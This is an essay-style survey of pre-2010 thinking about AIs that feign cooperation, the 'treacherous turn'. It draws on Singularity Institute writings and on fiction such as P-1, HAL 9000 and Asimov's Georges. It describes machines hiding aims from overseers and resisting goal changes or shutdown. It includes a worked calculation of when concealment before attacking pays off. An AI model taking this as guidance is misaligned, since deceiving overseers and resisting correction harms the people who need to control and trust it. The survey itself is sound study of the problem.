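# Early Worries About AI Feigning Friendliness, Before 2010

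## What it means for a machine to feign friendliness

An artificial intelligence (AI) feigns friendliness when it cooperates in order to hide an aim its observers would oppose. Such machines first appeared in fiction, and people argued about them well before AI safety became a research field. From 2001 the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, worked out theoretical reasons to take the possibility seriously. By then, researchers were also reporting simple robots and programs that misled each other or passed tests in unplanned ways. The best-known name for the worry is "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), an online timeline of early ideas, had already used the phrase, citing the forthcoming book.

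A machine feigns friendliness when three conditions all hold. First, it has an aim that the people watching it would oppose if they knew about it. Second, it has a model of what those people believe, which can be as simple as a prediction that certain acts will lead them to switch it off. Third, it behaves well because that model leads it to expect that they will see, and it would act differently if it expected them not to.

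An AI could resist a change to its goals simply because it predicts that the change would interfere with them, without any resentment or wish for power. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Singularity Institute's short introduction for general readers, illustrates this with a thought experiment about a self-modifying AI in a car factory. The AI has one fixed, top-level goal, which is to paint cars green. When the factory decides that it wants red cars and sets out to change the goal, the AI predicts that its future self would paint cars red, so fewer cars would end up green. It judges the change only by its current goal, so it resists.

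*What is Friendly AI?* discusses only open resistance, and adds that an infantlike AI would probably not have much success with it. To feign friendliness, an AI would also need a model of its programmers. If it expects them to rewrite it as soon as it resists, it has a reason to comply for now and wait. The article treats the underlying resistance to correction as avoidable. If an AI holds its goals as probable rather than certain, and knows that they came from fallible programmers, it can take a correction as better information about what they meant. The article judged the extra work "relatively small" next to building the AI's goal system at all, though nobody had built a system that could test that estimate.

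A machine's good behavior is feigned friendliness only if the machine chooses it for its effect on what its owners think. Suppose a program's goal is to acquire far more computing hardware than its owners would allow, and it earns money toward this by translating documents accurately. The owners would oppose its goal, but the program isn't yet feigning friendliness, because accurate translation pays whether or not they suspect anything. It starts to feign friendliness when it does something to keep their good opinion, such as leaving alone some hardware it could take because taking it would alarm them.

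### Cases that resemble it

The most familiar machine rebels are openly hostile. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers turn on the people who make them. One of them, Radius, who looks after the factory's library, smashes some statues. When Helena, the manager's wife, asks him why, he tells her that he will not work for her, that he does not want a master, and that he wants "to be master over people." He says this even though he is a captive and she can have him ground to powder in the stamping mill, whereas a machine that feigned friendliness would have apologized.

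The robots' international organization states its hostility just as openly, in a printed manifesto that proclaims man an enemy and commands robots everywhere to kill all mankind. In this part of the play, the human managers are the ones who pretend. They know that a revolt has begun overseas, but they tell Helena that a week without letters or telegrams is a holiday.

James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) has no long pretense either. Skynet, a computer network that runs American defenses, comes to see all humans as a threat, decides "in a microsecond" to exterminate them and starts a nuclear war. The cyborg it sends back in time looks human, but the disguise hides its nature from strangers rather than winning over people who are deciding whether to rely on it. The third film in the series (2003) comes closer to feigned friendliness. Skynet spreads across the Internet disguised as a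 virus, and its military owners respond by assigning Skynet to remove the infection.

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" concerns machines that are completely sincere. It appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, under a tagline that gave away the plot by saying that serving mankind was good but protecting it meant destroying it. Underhill, who sells household androids in a small town, finds a rival shop staffed by sleek black "humanoids." Each wears a name plate with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The first one he meets tells him, sincerely, that the humanoids have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. It offers him a free trial and mentions, as Underhill leaves, that it is time to discuss liquidating his business. The humanoids later replace police officers and bank tellers, forbid anything that might hurt anyone, and operate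 on the brains of people who resist, leaving them happy.

William H. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads the story as a comment on Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had made benevolent robots a regular feature of the same magazine. He says Williamson looked at Asimov's kind of robot from a different angle rather than going back to the monstrous robots of older fiction. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the novelette as an early treatment of how complex and fragile human values are. A powerful machine can ruin people's lives by following a rule that captures only some of what they care about.

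The humanoids' sales talk is a borderline case of feigned friendliness. "Eliminating human unhappiness" sounds better to Underhill than it would if he knew the method, and he opposes the aim once he understands it. Still, the humanoids follow their motto to the letter, whoever is watching, and they have no hidden purpose, so even a perfect lie detector would have passed them. The fault is in the goal itself, which is printed on the name plate for anyone to read.

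A machine can also deceive people on someone else's behalf. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from its crew. A machine in this position does put up a false front, and it may also model what its listeners believe, but the aim of the deception belongs to whoever gave the orders. An investigator should therefore look for the reason outside the machine, in a file or in somebody's memory, whereas there may be no such orders to find when a machine feigns friendliness.

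Failure by context change is harder to tell apart from feigned friendliness, because both can produce good behavior in every test and bad behavior afterwards. In a failure by context change, the machine hides nothing; it learned something that matched its makers' wishes in the situations they tried but not in others. *What is Friendly AI?* includes a harmless example in its explanation of how an AI might correct its beliefs. A program that has stored "the sky is blue" without qualification will give right answers until nightfall. A more serious example is a system that learns from pictures of smiling people to value smiles and, once it has the power, fills the world with tiny smiling faces instead of happy people. Neither system needs a model of its observers, and each would have behaved the same with nobody watching. A wider range of tests might have exposed the flaw in either system, but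 it would help against a machine that feigns friendliness only if the machine could not tell the tests from real situations.

### Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

Much of the pre-2010 theory on this subject came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2000 and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "Singularity" in its old name is the supposed point at which intelligence beyond the human level transforms the world in ways no one can predict. The vocabulary of the early debate largely comes from a near-book-length treatise by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, which published it in June 2001.

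Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for an AI that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The capital letter marks a technical term and does not imply that the AI copies human feelings of friendship. An Unfriendly AI is an advanced AI that lacks this property. Skynet is his obvious example, but an AI with no ill will can be just as Unfriendly. He discusses such a case, one that skeptics like to raise, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way.

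Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with a "seed AI", one that understands its own design and improves it, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good had described machines that design better machines in 1959, but Yudkowsky considered what designers should do about them. He told designers to prepare for a rise to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and he also thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome. In his view, they could not assume that humans would have any say during the changes, or that someone could shut down a first version that went wrong. Most of what anyone knew about a seed AI's conduct would therefore date from when it was weak, before it made the decisions that matter.

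Yudkowsky divided the work of building a Friendly AI into getting it to make a given decision correctly, giving it the ability to learn what is Friendly, and making it want to learn. He thought only the last problem was unique to Friendly AI, and that the others resembled problems AI researchers had to solve anyway. He denied that the challenge was to get an AI to exhibit some specific set of behaviors. This seems slightly at odds with a definition based entirely on behavior, but he argued that although people care about external results, those results come from what happens inside the mind, so designers need to be concerned with both.

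*What is Friendly AI?* warned, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." It also scorned the Hollywood picture of an AI that strains against its safeguards until they break. It argued that human-like hostility is a complicated product of evolution and will not appear in source code by itself, so designers don't need to pile up restraints against it. In 2001, then, the Institute presented a scheming machine as something a badly built goal system could produce, not as the default.

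### What good behavior tells an observer

If Friendliness depends on an AI's aims, and people mostly see its behavior, they need to know what they can infer about those aims when it behaves well. This question comes up in all the early material.

In a table of assumptions for designers, Yudkowsky advised against relying on humans being able to inspect an AI's thoughts. He said designers should assume that the AI's thinking is opaque and that it would probably succeed in hiding Unfriendly thoughts if it tried. These pessimistic assumptions were "conservative" in the engineer's sense. Someone forecasting revenue for a toll bridge is conservative to assume half the expected traffic, while someone building the bridge is conservative to assume ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky offered these as design assumptions, with no evidence in the table that an AI would try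 to hide its thoughts, and he warned that designers can always make their assumptions so harsh that the problem becomes impossible.

A scene in Čapek's play shows how good behavior can mislead people even when nobody means it to. No ship has reached the island for days, and Domin, the manager, knows that the robots overseas have seized railways and ships. Then the mail boat comes into view, on schedule for half past eleven, and the managers drink to the end of the revolt. One of them says that if the timetable holds, so do human and divine laws. The boat docks to the minute with bales of the robots' manifesto on board, and the colleague who brings the news remarks that "the Robots are great on punctuality."

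The managers could infer from the boat's arrival that somebody had put a ship to sea, but its punctuality gave them no evidence of who. Statisticians measure how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another with a likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If human and robot crews both dock on time nine days in ten, the ratio for a punctual docking is one, and seeing the boat dock on time should not change anyone's beliefs about the crew. Čapek gives no hint that the robots kept to the timetable to reassure anyone, whereas a machine that feigned friendliness would be trying to bring that ratio to one.

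Stories, arguments and experiments differ in how strongly they support claims about feigned friendliness. A story can show that a pattern of behavior is coherent and bring it to the attention of people who would not have thought of it, but its author decides how the machine turns out. An argument such as the one about the car factory shows what follows if an AI has fixed goals and can foresee the effects of changing them, so it is only as strong as those premises. Experiments let researchers observe actual machines, but the machines available before 2010 were so simple that it is often doubtful whether they had a model of anyone's beliefs.

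## Stories of machines that hide their aims until they are strong

Čapek's Radius announces that he wants to rule people even though they can still grind him to powder. Several later writers imagined machines that hide their aims until people can no longer easily stop them. Useful points of comparison are what each machine wants, how it appears to the people around it, what it gains by waiting, and what ends the pretense.

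A machine that waits risks discovery, so waiting makes sense only if its position improves enough in the meantime. Suppose a machine would have a 10 percent chance of winning a fight with its owners today and an 80 percent chance in three years, with a 30 percent risk that they discover its aims and shut it down before then. Waiting gives it a 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, chance of winning, so it should wait. But if it already had an 80 percent chance today, it should act at once, because waiting would give it at most a 70 percent chance.

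### A program that plays dead

*The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), by Thomas J. Ryan, is about a program that hides in other people's computers. Its creator, Gregory Burgess, discovers the IBM mainframe at the University of Waterloo in 1974. After reading an article on making matchboxes learn tic-tac-toe, he tries to write a program that learns to break into computers and take over the supervisor, the master program that controls everything else on a machine. Once it has taken over one computer, it tries to break into others over the telephone lines and adjusts its methods when it fails. After the university catches and expels him, Gregory rents time on commercial computers and gives the program routines that help it avoid notice.

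The new version works too well. P-1, whose name is short for "Privileged One", takes over 114 systems on its first day, according to Kirkus Reviews (1977). Gregory is afraid that someone will trace it to him, so he sends in another program to kill it. When P-1 stops answering his commands, he assumes it is dead and gets on with his life.

P-1 spends the next three years spreading. *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (Palo Alto Networks, 2018) describes how P-1 stays hidden. It falsifies the reports that show how much of a computer's capacity is in use, and it disables the blinking lights on the machines. Spreading by telephone is expensive, but P-1 is inside the banks' computers and can hide the charges. It leaves any computer where it thinks someone may suspect it. It also keeps the mainframes doing their daily work, so they look like ordinary machines under their owners' control.

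P-1 chooses to end its silence. In 1977, the mainframe at the company where Gregory works as a programmer halts and prints a request to call him. P-1 tells him that it has become conscious and now occupies some 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States. It also explains that its motives came from a program Gregory had written to look for more memory and avoid detection. Those two drives were similar enough to hunger and fear for a mind to begin developing.

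P-1 now wants security. It has heard of an experimental memory large enough to hold all of it in one place, and it also wants Pi Delta, a heavily protected military computer that can run for long periods without outside supplies. It needs people to get either one, because it can break into computers but can't build them. So it gives Gregory money to start a company and recruit the memory's inventor.

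The plan goes wrong when Burke, a Navy investigator, works out that the intruder in Pi Delta's systems is a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and the inventor persuade P-1 to work as the complex's security monitor. P-1 compiles personality profiles of the people it deals with and decides that Burke is dangerous. It alters a flight controller's display so that the controller gives bad instructions, and Burke's plane crashes.

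The military concludes that P-1 is unstable and attacks the complex. P-1 resists by setting off explosives around the building until Gregory's side persuades it to let the soldiers in so that fewer people die. Gregory dies trying to stop the soldiers from blowing up the computer, and P-1, upset at his death, detonates the remaining explosives and destroys the building. Months later his widow, Linda, types "p 1" on a terminal at Waterloo. As she turns to leave, the terminal prints "OOLCAY ITAY", which is Pig Latin for "cool it".

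### The claim that "P-1" contains a treacherous turn

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credited Ryan's novel with several ideas that AI theorists later took up. One, which is plainly in the book, is that a self-improving AI could quietly take over a computer network. Another is that an AI will develop "convergent instrumental" goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any other goal. A third is the treacherous turn. On Muehlhauser's account, P-1 learns to fake its own death so it can grow in secret and turn on humans later.

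The second idea fits the novel less well than Muehlhauser suggests. A convergent instrumental goal is one that an AI works out for itself as a means to another goal, as the car-factory AI would if it protected itself to keep painting cars green. Gregory, however, programmed P-1 to gather memory and avoid detection. Ryan does show these drives growing far beyond what Gregory intended. *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014), a science fiction blog review, describes how P-1 wants a modest computer and then the world's largest, and how its wish for safety makes it willing to murder.

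In the faked death, P-1 goes silent, and Gregory's mistaken belief that it is dead gives it three years to grow. But P-1 is not yet conscious when it goes silent and is still carrying out evasion routines Gregory gave it, so it is doubtful that it had any plan at that stage to turn on people later. The end of the book has a better example. By then P-1 understands people well, has just watched soldiers try to destroy it, and stays quiet for months while everyone takes it for dead. Ryan ends the novel with the message to Linda, so the reader never learns whether P-1 would have turned on people.

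The killing of Burke comes closest to the turn itself. P-1 has accepted a position of trust at a complex it has wanted for years. It uses what it learns about people to choose Burke as its victim, and it makes his death look like a controller's mistake. This comes close to feigned friendliness, but P-1 took the job because Gregory and the inventor persuaded it to, and the military already knew that it had broken into Pi Delta. The soldiers then attack before P-1 makes any general move against people.

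Readers have disagreed about how sinister P-1 is. *Book Review* (2011), on another science fiction blog, says that Gregory and the Pentagon's experts realize too late that P-1's ambitions go far beyond serving its creator. SF Encyclopedia's *Ryan, Thomas J* instead stresses that P-1 must decide "the proper thing to do" and, fortunately for the humans, moves towards adulthood. The plot supports both readings, since P-1 crashes Burke's plane but also lets armed men into its own building to spare lives.

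Ryan is vague about how P-1 learned to model people. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer (2009), in *The Adolescence of P-1*, quotes a passage in which the narrator says the program "snookered John Burke and the entire Pi Delta/Pentagon security arrangement" and describes it as a keen reader of Shakespeare, Twain and three daily newspapers. Sawyer likes the novel but complains that Ryan skips the hard part, which is how the program comes to understand a single word of English. To fool investigators, a machine needs some grasp of what they will look for and what will satisfy them, and Ryan simply gives P-1 that ability.

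Muehlhauser's attribution is therefore about half right. Ryan described a machine that grows in secret until it is hard to kill, and he worked out the practical details with unusual care, but his machine does not win people's trust by cooperating and then carry out a planned attack once it is strong. When P-1 reveals itself to Gregory, it asks for help. By then it could do enormous damage, but it still depends on people for electricity and new hardware, so an attack would probably have destroyed it as well.

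### Advisers with plans of their own

Asimov had come closer to the pretense three years earlier, in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), in which robots serving as consultants to their manufacturer plan to replace humanity. They do this without breaking any of the three laws that Asimov's robots obey. In order of priority, robots may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, they must obey human orders, and they must protect themselves. Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of the "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which robots destroy their creator (quoted in Roger Clarke, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, 1993). His earlier story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) features a robot that hides from its owners.

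The company in the story, U.S. Robots, has two years left before it goes out of business. Governments ban robots on Earth, and the public is afraid of them despite the Three Laws of Robotics. Using robots on Earth also poses a technical problem. In space they work among trained scientists and engineers, but on Earth they would take orders from children, criminals and well-meaning people who don't know what they are asking for. Keith Harriman, the director of research, builds a series of robots called George that at first obey everyone and gradually learn whose orders they should follow. He then asks one of them, George Ten, how to make people accept robots.

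George Ten says that it can't make further progress without talking to its predecessor, George Nine, and the company lets them confer. Together they recommend small, simple robots that look nothing like people, starting with an artificial bird that controls insect pests. Such machines would help the environment and get the public used to robots. Their brains would be so limited that they wouldn't need the Three Laws. The advice is good and gives Harriman a way to save the company, so the Georges go into storage.

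Asimov shows the robots' reasoning only in the last scene, when the two have just enough power to exchange a few words at long intervals. They have learned to obey the human beings who are most fit by mind, character and knowledge, and to ignore superficial differences such as skin color. They decide that a metal body is another superficial difference, so a robot can count as a human being. As Clarke describes it, the speaker comes to see his companion as a human "more fit than the others." The Georges will therefore put themselves first whenever the laws mention human beings.

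The website Writing Atlas, in *Isaac Asimov That Thou Art Mindful of Him*, summarizes the plot as a trick in which the robots decide that they count as human, plan for robots to dominate all other life, and fool people into replacing parts of nature with machines, beginning with the bird. They then wait for human anxiety to fade. The last scene supports much of this, but readers learn of the Georges' conclusions only after they have recommended the bird, so it's less clear how much of the plan they had in mind at the time. If they gave the advice honestly and only later saw what it made possible, they were not feigning friendliness then, though either way they are certainly hiding something by the end.

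Harriman could not have learned much about the Georges' motives from the quality of their advice. An honest adviser who wanted to save the company might also have suggested the bird, for the same reasons the Georges gave, so the advice was about as likely to come from an honest adviser as from a deceptive one. Asking the robots directly might not have helped either, because they had reasoned that Harriman's orders no longer ranked first.

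Part of the trouble is that the Georges' rule fails when its context changes. Harriman wanted a rule that would sort wise people from foolish ones, and the one the Georges learned does this well until they apply it to themselves. They then have an aim that Harriman would oppose and a good reason to hide it. A machine can thus begin with an innocent misunderstanding and end by feigning friendliness, without anyone giving it a hostile goal. The Georges are still keeping up the pretense when the story ends, and they lose almost nothing by waiting, since people will build the robots, wear down the public's fear and pay for it all while the two of them sit in storage.

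In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the TechnoCore is a civilization of AIs that broke away from human control long before the story begins. It has since acted as an ally of the Hegemony, the government of most human worlds, and has given people advice for centuries. Its advisers speak to the Hegemony's leaders through holograms, and it supplies the farcasters, gateways that let people step instantly from one planet to another. The Hegemony does not know where the AIs physically are. *From Farcasters to the TechnoCore* (2026), an essay on the first novel, describes the Hegemony as a state that looks sovereign but depends for its survival on systems it does not fully understand.

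The TechnoCore's aims are hard to state because its members disagree. In the first novel, an artificial man whom the AIs made in the likeness of the poet John Keats hires a detective and tells her that the AIs have split into three camps. The Stables want to keep living alongside humans, while the Volatiles consider humans a danger and want to get rid of them. The Ultimates want to build a far greater intelligence, even if it replaces the existing AIs. The Hegemony deals with the TechnoCore as a single ally. By the client's account, some of the friendliness the Hegemony receives may be real, but a sincere message from one faction would tell its leaders little about what the others intend.

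The second novel reveals that the AIs live inside the farcaster network and use the brains of people passing through it as computing hardware, so every trip helps the AIs with their own project. Over time, the human worlds rely more on the gateways for trade and food, which makes it harder for people to break with the TechnoCore. The machine in Ryan's novel becomes harder to kill mainly by copying itself, whereas much of the TechnoCore's protection comes from people's dependence on it.

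The pretense ends during a war. Fleets attack the Hegemony's worlds, and its leaders blame the Ousters, humans who live in deep space. The fleets actually belong to the TechnoCore, whose representative offers the Hegemony a terrible new weapon to use in response. Meina Gladstone, the head of the government, learns the truth in time, largely through another copy of Keats. She orders the destruction of the farcaster network, which cuts the AIs off but leaves hundreds of worlds isolated, and many people die.

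In both books, the important information about the TechnoCore comes from beings that the AIs made themselves, which are the nearest thing in the story to defectors. Gladstone doesn't catch the TechnoCore by testing it or by noticing a flaw in its advice. Simmons also separates the problem of discovering that an adviser is hostile from the problem of being able to act on that knowledge, which other writers tend to treat as one. After centuries of dependence, the Hegemony finds the second problem nearly as hard as the first.

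### Shorter waits, and a friend who hides

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) opens with a machine that needs to hide only until people finish building it. Researchers from a human civilization called the Straumli Realm find an archive billions of years old and follow its instructions, hoping to gain valuable technology. They take precautions, but the programs they assemble form a mind in their local network before they understand what is happening. The mind stays hidden while they keep working. Some of the researchers grow suspicious and secretly prepare to escape. When the mind has enough power, it attacks, and only one ship gets away. It then begins a war across much of the galaxy.

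Vinge's machine fits the later idea of a treacherous turn better than P-1 does, since it attacks as soon as it is ready. It doesn't have to be especially charming, because the researchers want the project to succeed and each step that appears to work gives them a reason to take the next one.

In the computer game *System Shock 2* (1999), an AI fools the player by posing as a human ally. A soldier wakes on a starship overrun by monsters, and a voice claiming to be a scientist named Janice Polito guides him by radio, telling him where to go and rewarding him with upgrades. When he reaches Polito's office, he finds that she has been dead for some time. The voice belongs to SHODAN, the AI enemy from the first game. She created the monsters, but they have rebelled against her, and she needs a human to fight them.

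SHODAN uses the false identity to get the soldier to obey her at a time when he would otherwise have refused. She later reveals herself, and he keeps working with her because they share an enemy. For the second half of the game, he is openly allied with a machine he knows is hostile. Once he has beaten the monsters, she no longer needs him, and she turns on him as she tries to remake reality to suit herself. A player could have predicted this without knowing her thoughts, by asking what would happen to the alliance once its purpose was gone.

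In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the machine has no reason to pretend because it is powerful from the start. The United States gives a computer, Colossus, complete control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so nobody can interfere. Almost at once, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments try to cut the connection, the machines use their missiles to enforce their demands. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the novel as an early story about an arms race in which one computer improves itself until it can take over the planet, but in the book the two machines join forces.

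Colossus may not have had its later aims when the Americans switched it on, but it had little to gain by hiding them anyway. It was already about as powerful as it needed to be, so by the earlier calculation its chance of winning was high from the first day. People do more of the pretending in this story. Forbin, the scientist who designed Colossus, convinces it that a colleague is his mistress so that the two can plot against it unwatched.

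Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, published as a book the same year, has a machine that conceals a great deal but is still the hero's friend. Mike, short for Mycroft Holmes, runs most of the systems in a lunar colony for the Authority, which governs the colony from Earth. He became conscious after the Authority kept adding hardware to him. According to SF Encyclopedia, early science fiction tended to assume that intelligence would follow naturally once the engineers had solved their problems, and both Mike and P-1 fit that tradition. A publisher's synopsis on Open Library advertised P-1 as the most charming and frightening literary "child" since Mike.

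Only Manuel, the technician who repairs him, knows that Mike is awake. Mike is lonely and likes jokes, and he once issued a janitor an absurdly large paycheck as a joke. When Manuel joins a revolution against the Authority, Mike joins too, partly for company and fun. He keeps the Authority's telephones and air supply running while he hides the conspirators' calls and calculates their odds of success. He also invents a human leader for them, Adam Selene, who speaks to the public but never appears in person.

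From the Authority's point of view, Mike meets every condition for feigned friendliness. He has an aim it would oppose, knows what it believes, and keeps working reliably so that it won't suspect him. Readers don't think of him as treacherous because they want the revolution to win. A machine can therefore be loyal to one group by feigning friendliness toward another.

Manuel's grounds for trusting Mike are also weaker than they look. He believes in the friendship because Mike tells him secrets and takes risks for him, but a machine that wanted to use the rebels to escape the Authority might do the same. Heinlein gives no sign that Mike is doing this, and Mike gains little personal power from the victory, but Manuel narrates the story, so readers have only his impression of Mike. The revolution ends Mike's pretense towards the Authority, but the public still believes that Adam Selene was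 a man. After Earth bombards the colony, Mike stops speaking, and Manuel never finds out whether he is dead.

Yudkowsky later objected to using fiction as evidence about real AI, but these plots can still be compared as descriptions of how a machine might hide its aims.

| Work | What the machine wants | How it appears | What it gains by waiting | What ends the pretense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966) | Control of the world, once linked to Guardian | A defense computer | Very little, since it already has the missiles | Its own open demands |
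| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | Company, jokes and success for its friends | A reliable utility computer | Secrecy for the revolution | The revolt, though the public never learns the truth |
| "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) | Priority for robots like itself | A helpful consultant, then a machine in storage | Public acceptance of robots | Nothing within the story |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Survival, memory and a secure home | Dead to its creator, and an ordinary mainframe to everyone else | Some 20,000 computers | Its own request for Gregory's help |
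| *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1989, 1990) | Different things for different factions, including a greater intelligence | An ally and adviser | Use of human brains and growing human dependence | Inside information during a war |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep*, opening (1992) | Power over other civilizations | Useful technology from an old archive | Completion by its human builders | Its own attack once it is strong |
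| *System Shock 2* (1999) | Defeat of its rebel creations, then godlike power | A human scientist, then an open ally | A soldier's help | Its own unmasking, followed by betrayal after the victory |

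## Stories of machines that lie because of their orders

P-1 and SHODAN deceive people to get things they want for themselves. In other stories, a machine deceives people because of its instructions. Sometimes it serves a hidden principal, meaning a person or organization that the people around it don't know it works for. Sometimes nobody wants the deception, but the machine's rules conflict, or one of them applies more broadly than its writers realized.

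A machine that lies only because it was ordered to would stop if whoever gave the order withdrew it, while a machine that lies for its own aim would probably keep lying whatever its orders were. HAL 9000, the best-known deceptive computer in fiction, first keeps someone else's secret and later hides a plan of its own.

### HAL 9000

Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name both appeared in 1968. In an author's note to the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Clarke recalls working on the novel and the film together, sometimes revising the manuscript after watching footage based on an earlier version of the story. The two are therefore similar, but they differ in several ways that affect how HAL's lies appear.

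In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship Discovery is traveling to Jupiter in the film and to Saturn in Clarke's novel. David Bowman and Frank Poole run it with HAL's help while three other astronauts hibernate. Officials on Earth have found a black monolith on the Moon, the first evidence of intelligent life elsewhere, and the voyage is really meant to investigate it. HAL and the three sleepers know this, but Bowman and Poole don't, and HAL has to keep it from them for months. Clarke explains in the novel that the planners didn't tell the two men because they would be on television around the world during the first weeks of the flight, and such a secret would affect their voices and attitudes.

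In the novel, HAL then warns that the AE-35 unit, a small circuit that keeps the main antenna pointed at Earth, may fail within 72 hours. Poole goes outside and replaces it, but the old unit passes every test. Mission Control reports that its two computers of the same model indicate that HAL made a mistake, and says it may have to disconnect HAL temporarily to study its program. HAL soon predicts that the replacement will fail too. When Bowman asks if something is bothering it, HAL blames the antenna system or the crew's tests and says it is incapable of error.

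Mission Control decides to disconnect HAL, but the antenna swings away from Earth while the chief programmer is still reading out the instructions. HAL announces that the unit has failed as predicted and asks whether the men's confidence in HAL is fully restored. Bowman says that it is, and apologizes. The correct prediction isn't good evidence of HAL's skill, because HAL controls the antenna and could have caused the failure. When Bowman tries to steer the antenna by hand, he notices what seems to be a spurious control signal, but he doesn't connect it with HAL.

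In the novel, the astronauts discuss HAL where it can hear them, and choose their words politely to avoid embarrassing a colleague. In the film, they shut themselves in a pod to talk privately. As *Reflecting on Hal-9000* recounts, they agree to put the original unit back and to disconnect HAL if it doesn't fail. HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips through the pod's window and learns of the plan.

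The killings also differ. In the novel, Poole is outside removing the second unit when HAL drives a pod into him. Bowman asks for manual control of the hibernation chambers so he can wake the others. HAL argues with him, suggests a stress pill, and cites a rule that lets the computer take over when the crew is dead or incapacitated. When Bowman threatens to disconnect it completely, HAL immediately calls him the boss, promises to follow all his orders, and hands over the controls. As the first sleeper begins to wake, HAL opens the airlock doors and lets out the ship's air. The three sleepers die, and Bowman barely reaches an emergency shelter.

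HAL's surrender is the closest either version comes to feigned friendliness, though nobody had ordered HAL to pretend to give in. By then it intends to survive and continue the mission alone, it knows that Bowman is ready to disconnect it, and its obedience removes his reason to do so immediately. Clarke doesn't describe HAL's reasoning here, so HAL could have meant its promise and changed its mind a few minutes later, but that seems unlikely.

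The film's HAL is more open about its intentions once the killing starts. It kills Poole, turns off the sleepers' life support while Bowman is in a pod trying to recover the body, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* quotes HAL telling him that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and starts removing HAL's memory modules. HAL admits to "some very poor decisions", promises its work will return to normal and says it wants to help.

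### What made HAL lie

In the novel, HAL exists to carry out its program, and concealing the truth gives it something like guilt. The conflict between telling the truth and hiding it leads HAL to make mistakes that it would deny making. Mission Control monitors HAL's performance through the link with Earth, which comes to feel like the voice of a conscience HAL can no longer fully obey. HAL tries to break the link without admitting this "even to himself," so the false fault report is partly self-deception. Clarke says that HAL might have coped if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. HAL has never slept, so it doesn't know it could wake up again and takes disconnection to be death.

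In *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, gives a more technical diagnosis. HAL's basic purpose was to process information "without distortion or concealment", and the secrecy order contradicted it. The contradiction trapped HAL in what Chandra calls a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop", an invented term for a kind of machine paranoia. Killing the crew resolved the contradiction, because HAL could then keep the secret without lying to anyone. An essay in the magazine Reactor similarly describes HAL as a machine with no morality, only a "reward function", a formula for scoring its own success, that is easier to satisfy once the crew is dead.

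HAL's conflicting orders can explain the attacks on Poole and Bowman, but they don't fit the other three deaths very well. The three sleeping crew members already knew the secret, so HAL had no need to lie to them. The first novel's explanation fits their deaths better, since Bowman was waking people who could have helped him disconnect HAL. The conflict can therefore account for the original lie and the strain that followed, but most of the killing seems to come from HAL's wish to stay switched on.

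The film leaves HAL's motives much more open than the novel does. The audience learns of the secrecy from a recorded briefing that plays only after Bowman has disabled HAL, and no character links the secrecy to the fault report. HAL might have made an honest mistake about the antenna and then killed to protect itself and the mission. One earlier scene favors the novel's explanation. Just before reporting the fault, HAL tells Bowman that it suspects there are "some extremely odd things about this mission." HAL already knows what is odd about the mission, so it may be trying to find out how much Bowman knows, or looking for a way to stop hiding the truth.

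Officials deliberately ordered HAL to keep the secret, so anyone who could read its orders would have found the instruction. Bowman and Poole could not have found it so easily, because they were the people HAL was told to keep the secret from. But the instruction alone would not have shown that HAL was going to kill anyone. To predict that, an inspector would have had to read it together with HAL's commitment to accuracy and its emergency orders to continue the mission alone, and then ask what HAL would do if someone tried to disconnect it. Mission Control partly works this out when it compares HAL with its two sister computers and diagnoses a "programming conflict". Clarke doesn't mention whether those computers had the same secret orders. If they didn't, their disagreement with HAL was a clue that the trouble lay in its orders rather than its design.

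A rule requiring HAL to be honest with its makers would not have prevented the original deception either. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a transparency injunction that tells an AI not to hide things from its programmers. This injunction would have let HAL keep a secret from the crew, and would have applied only when HAL concealed its own faults and cut the link with Earth.

### Whether HAL was to blame

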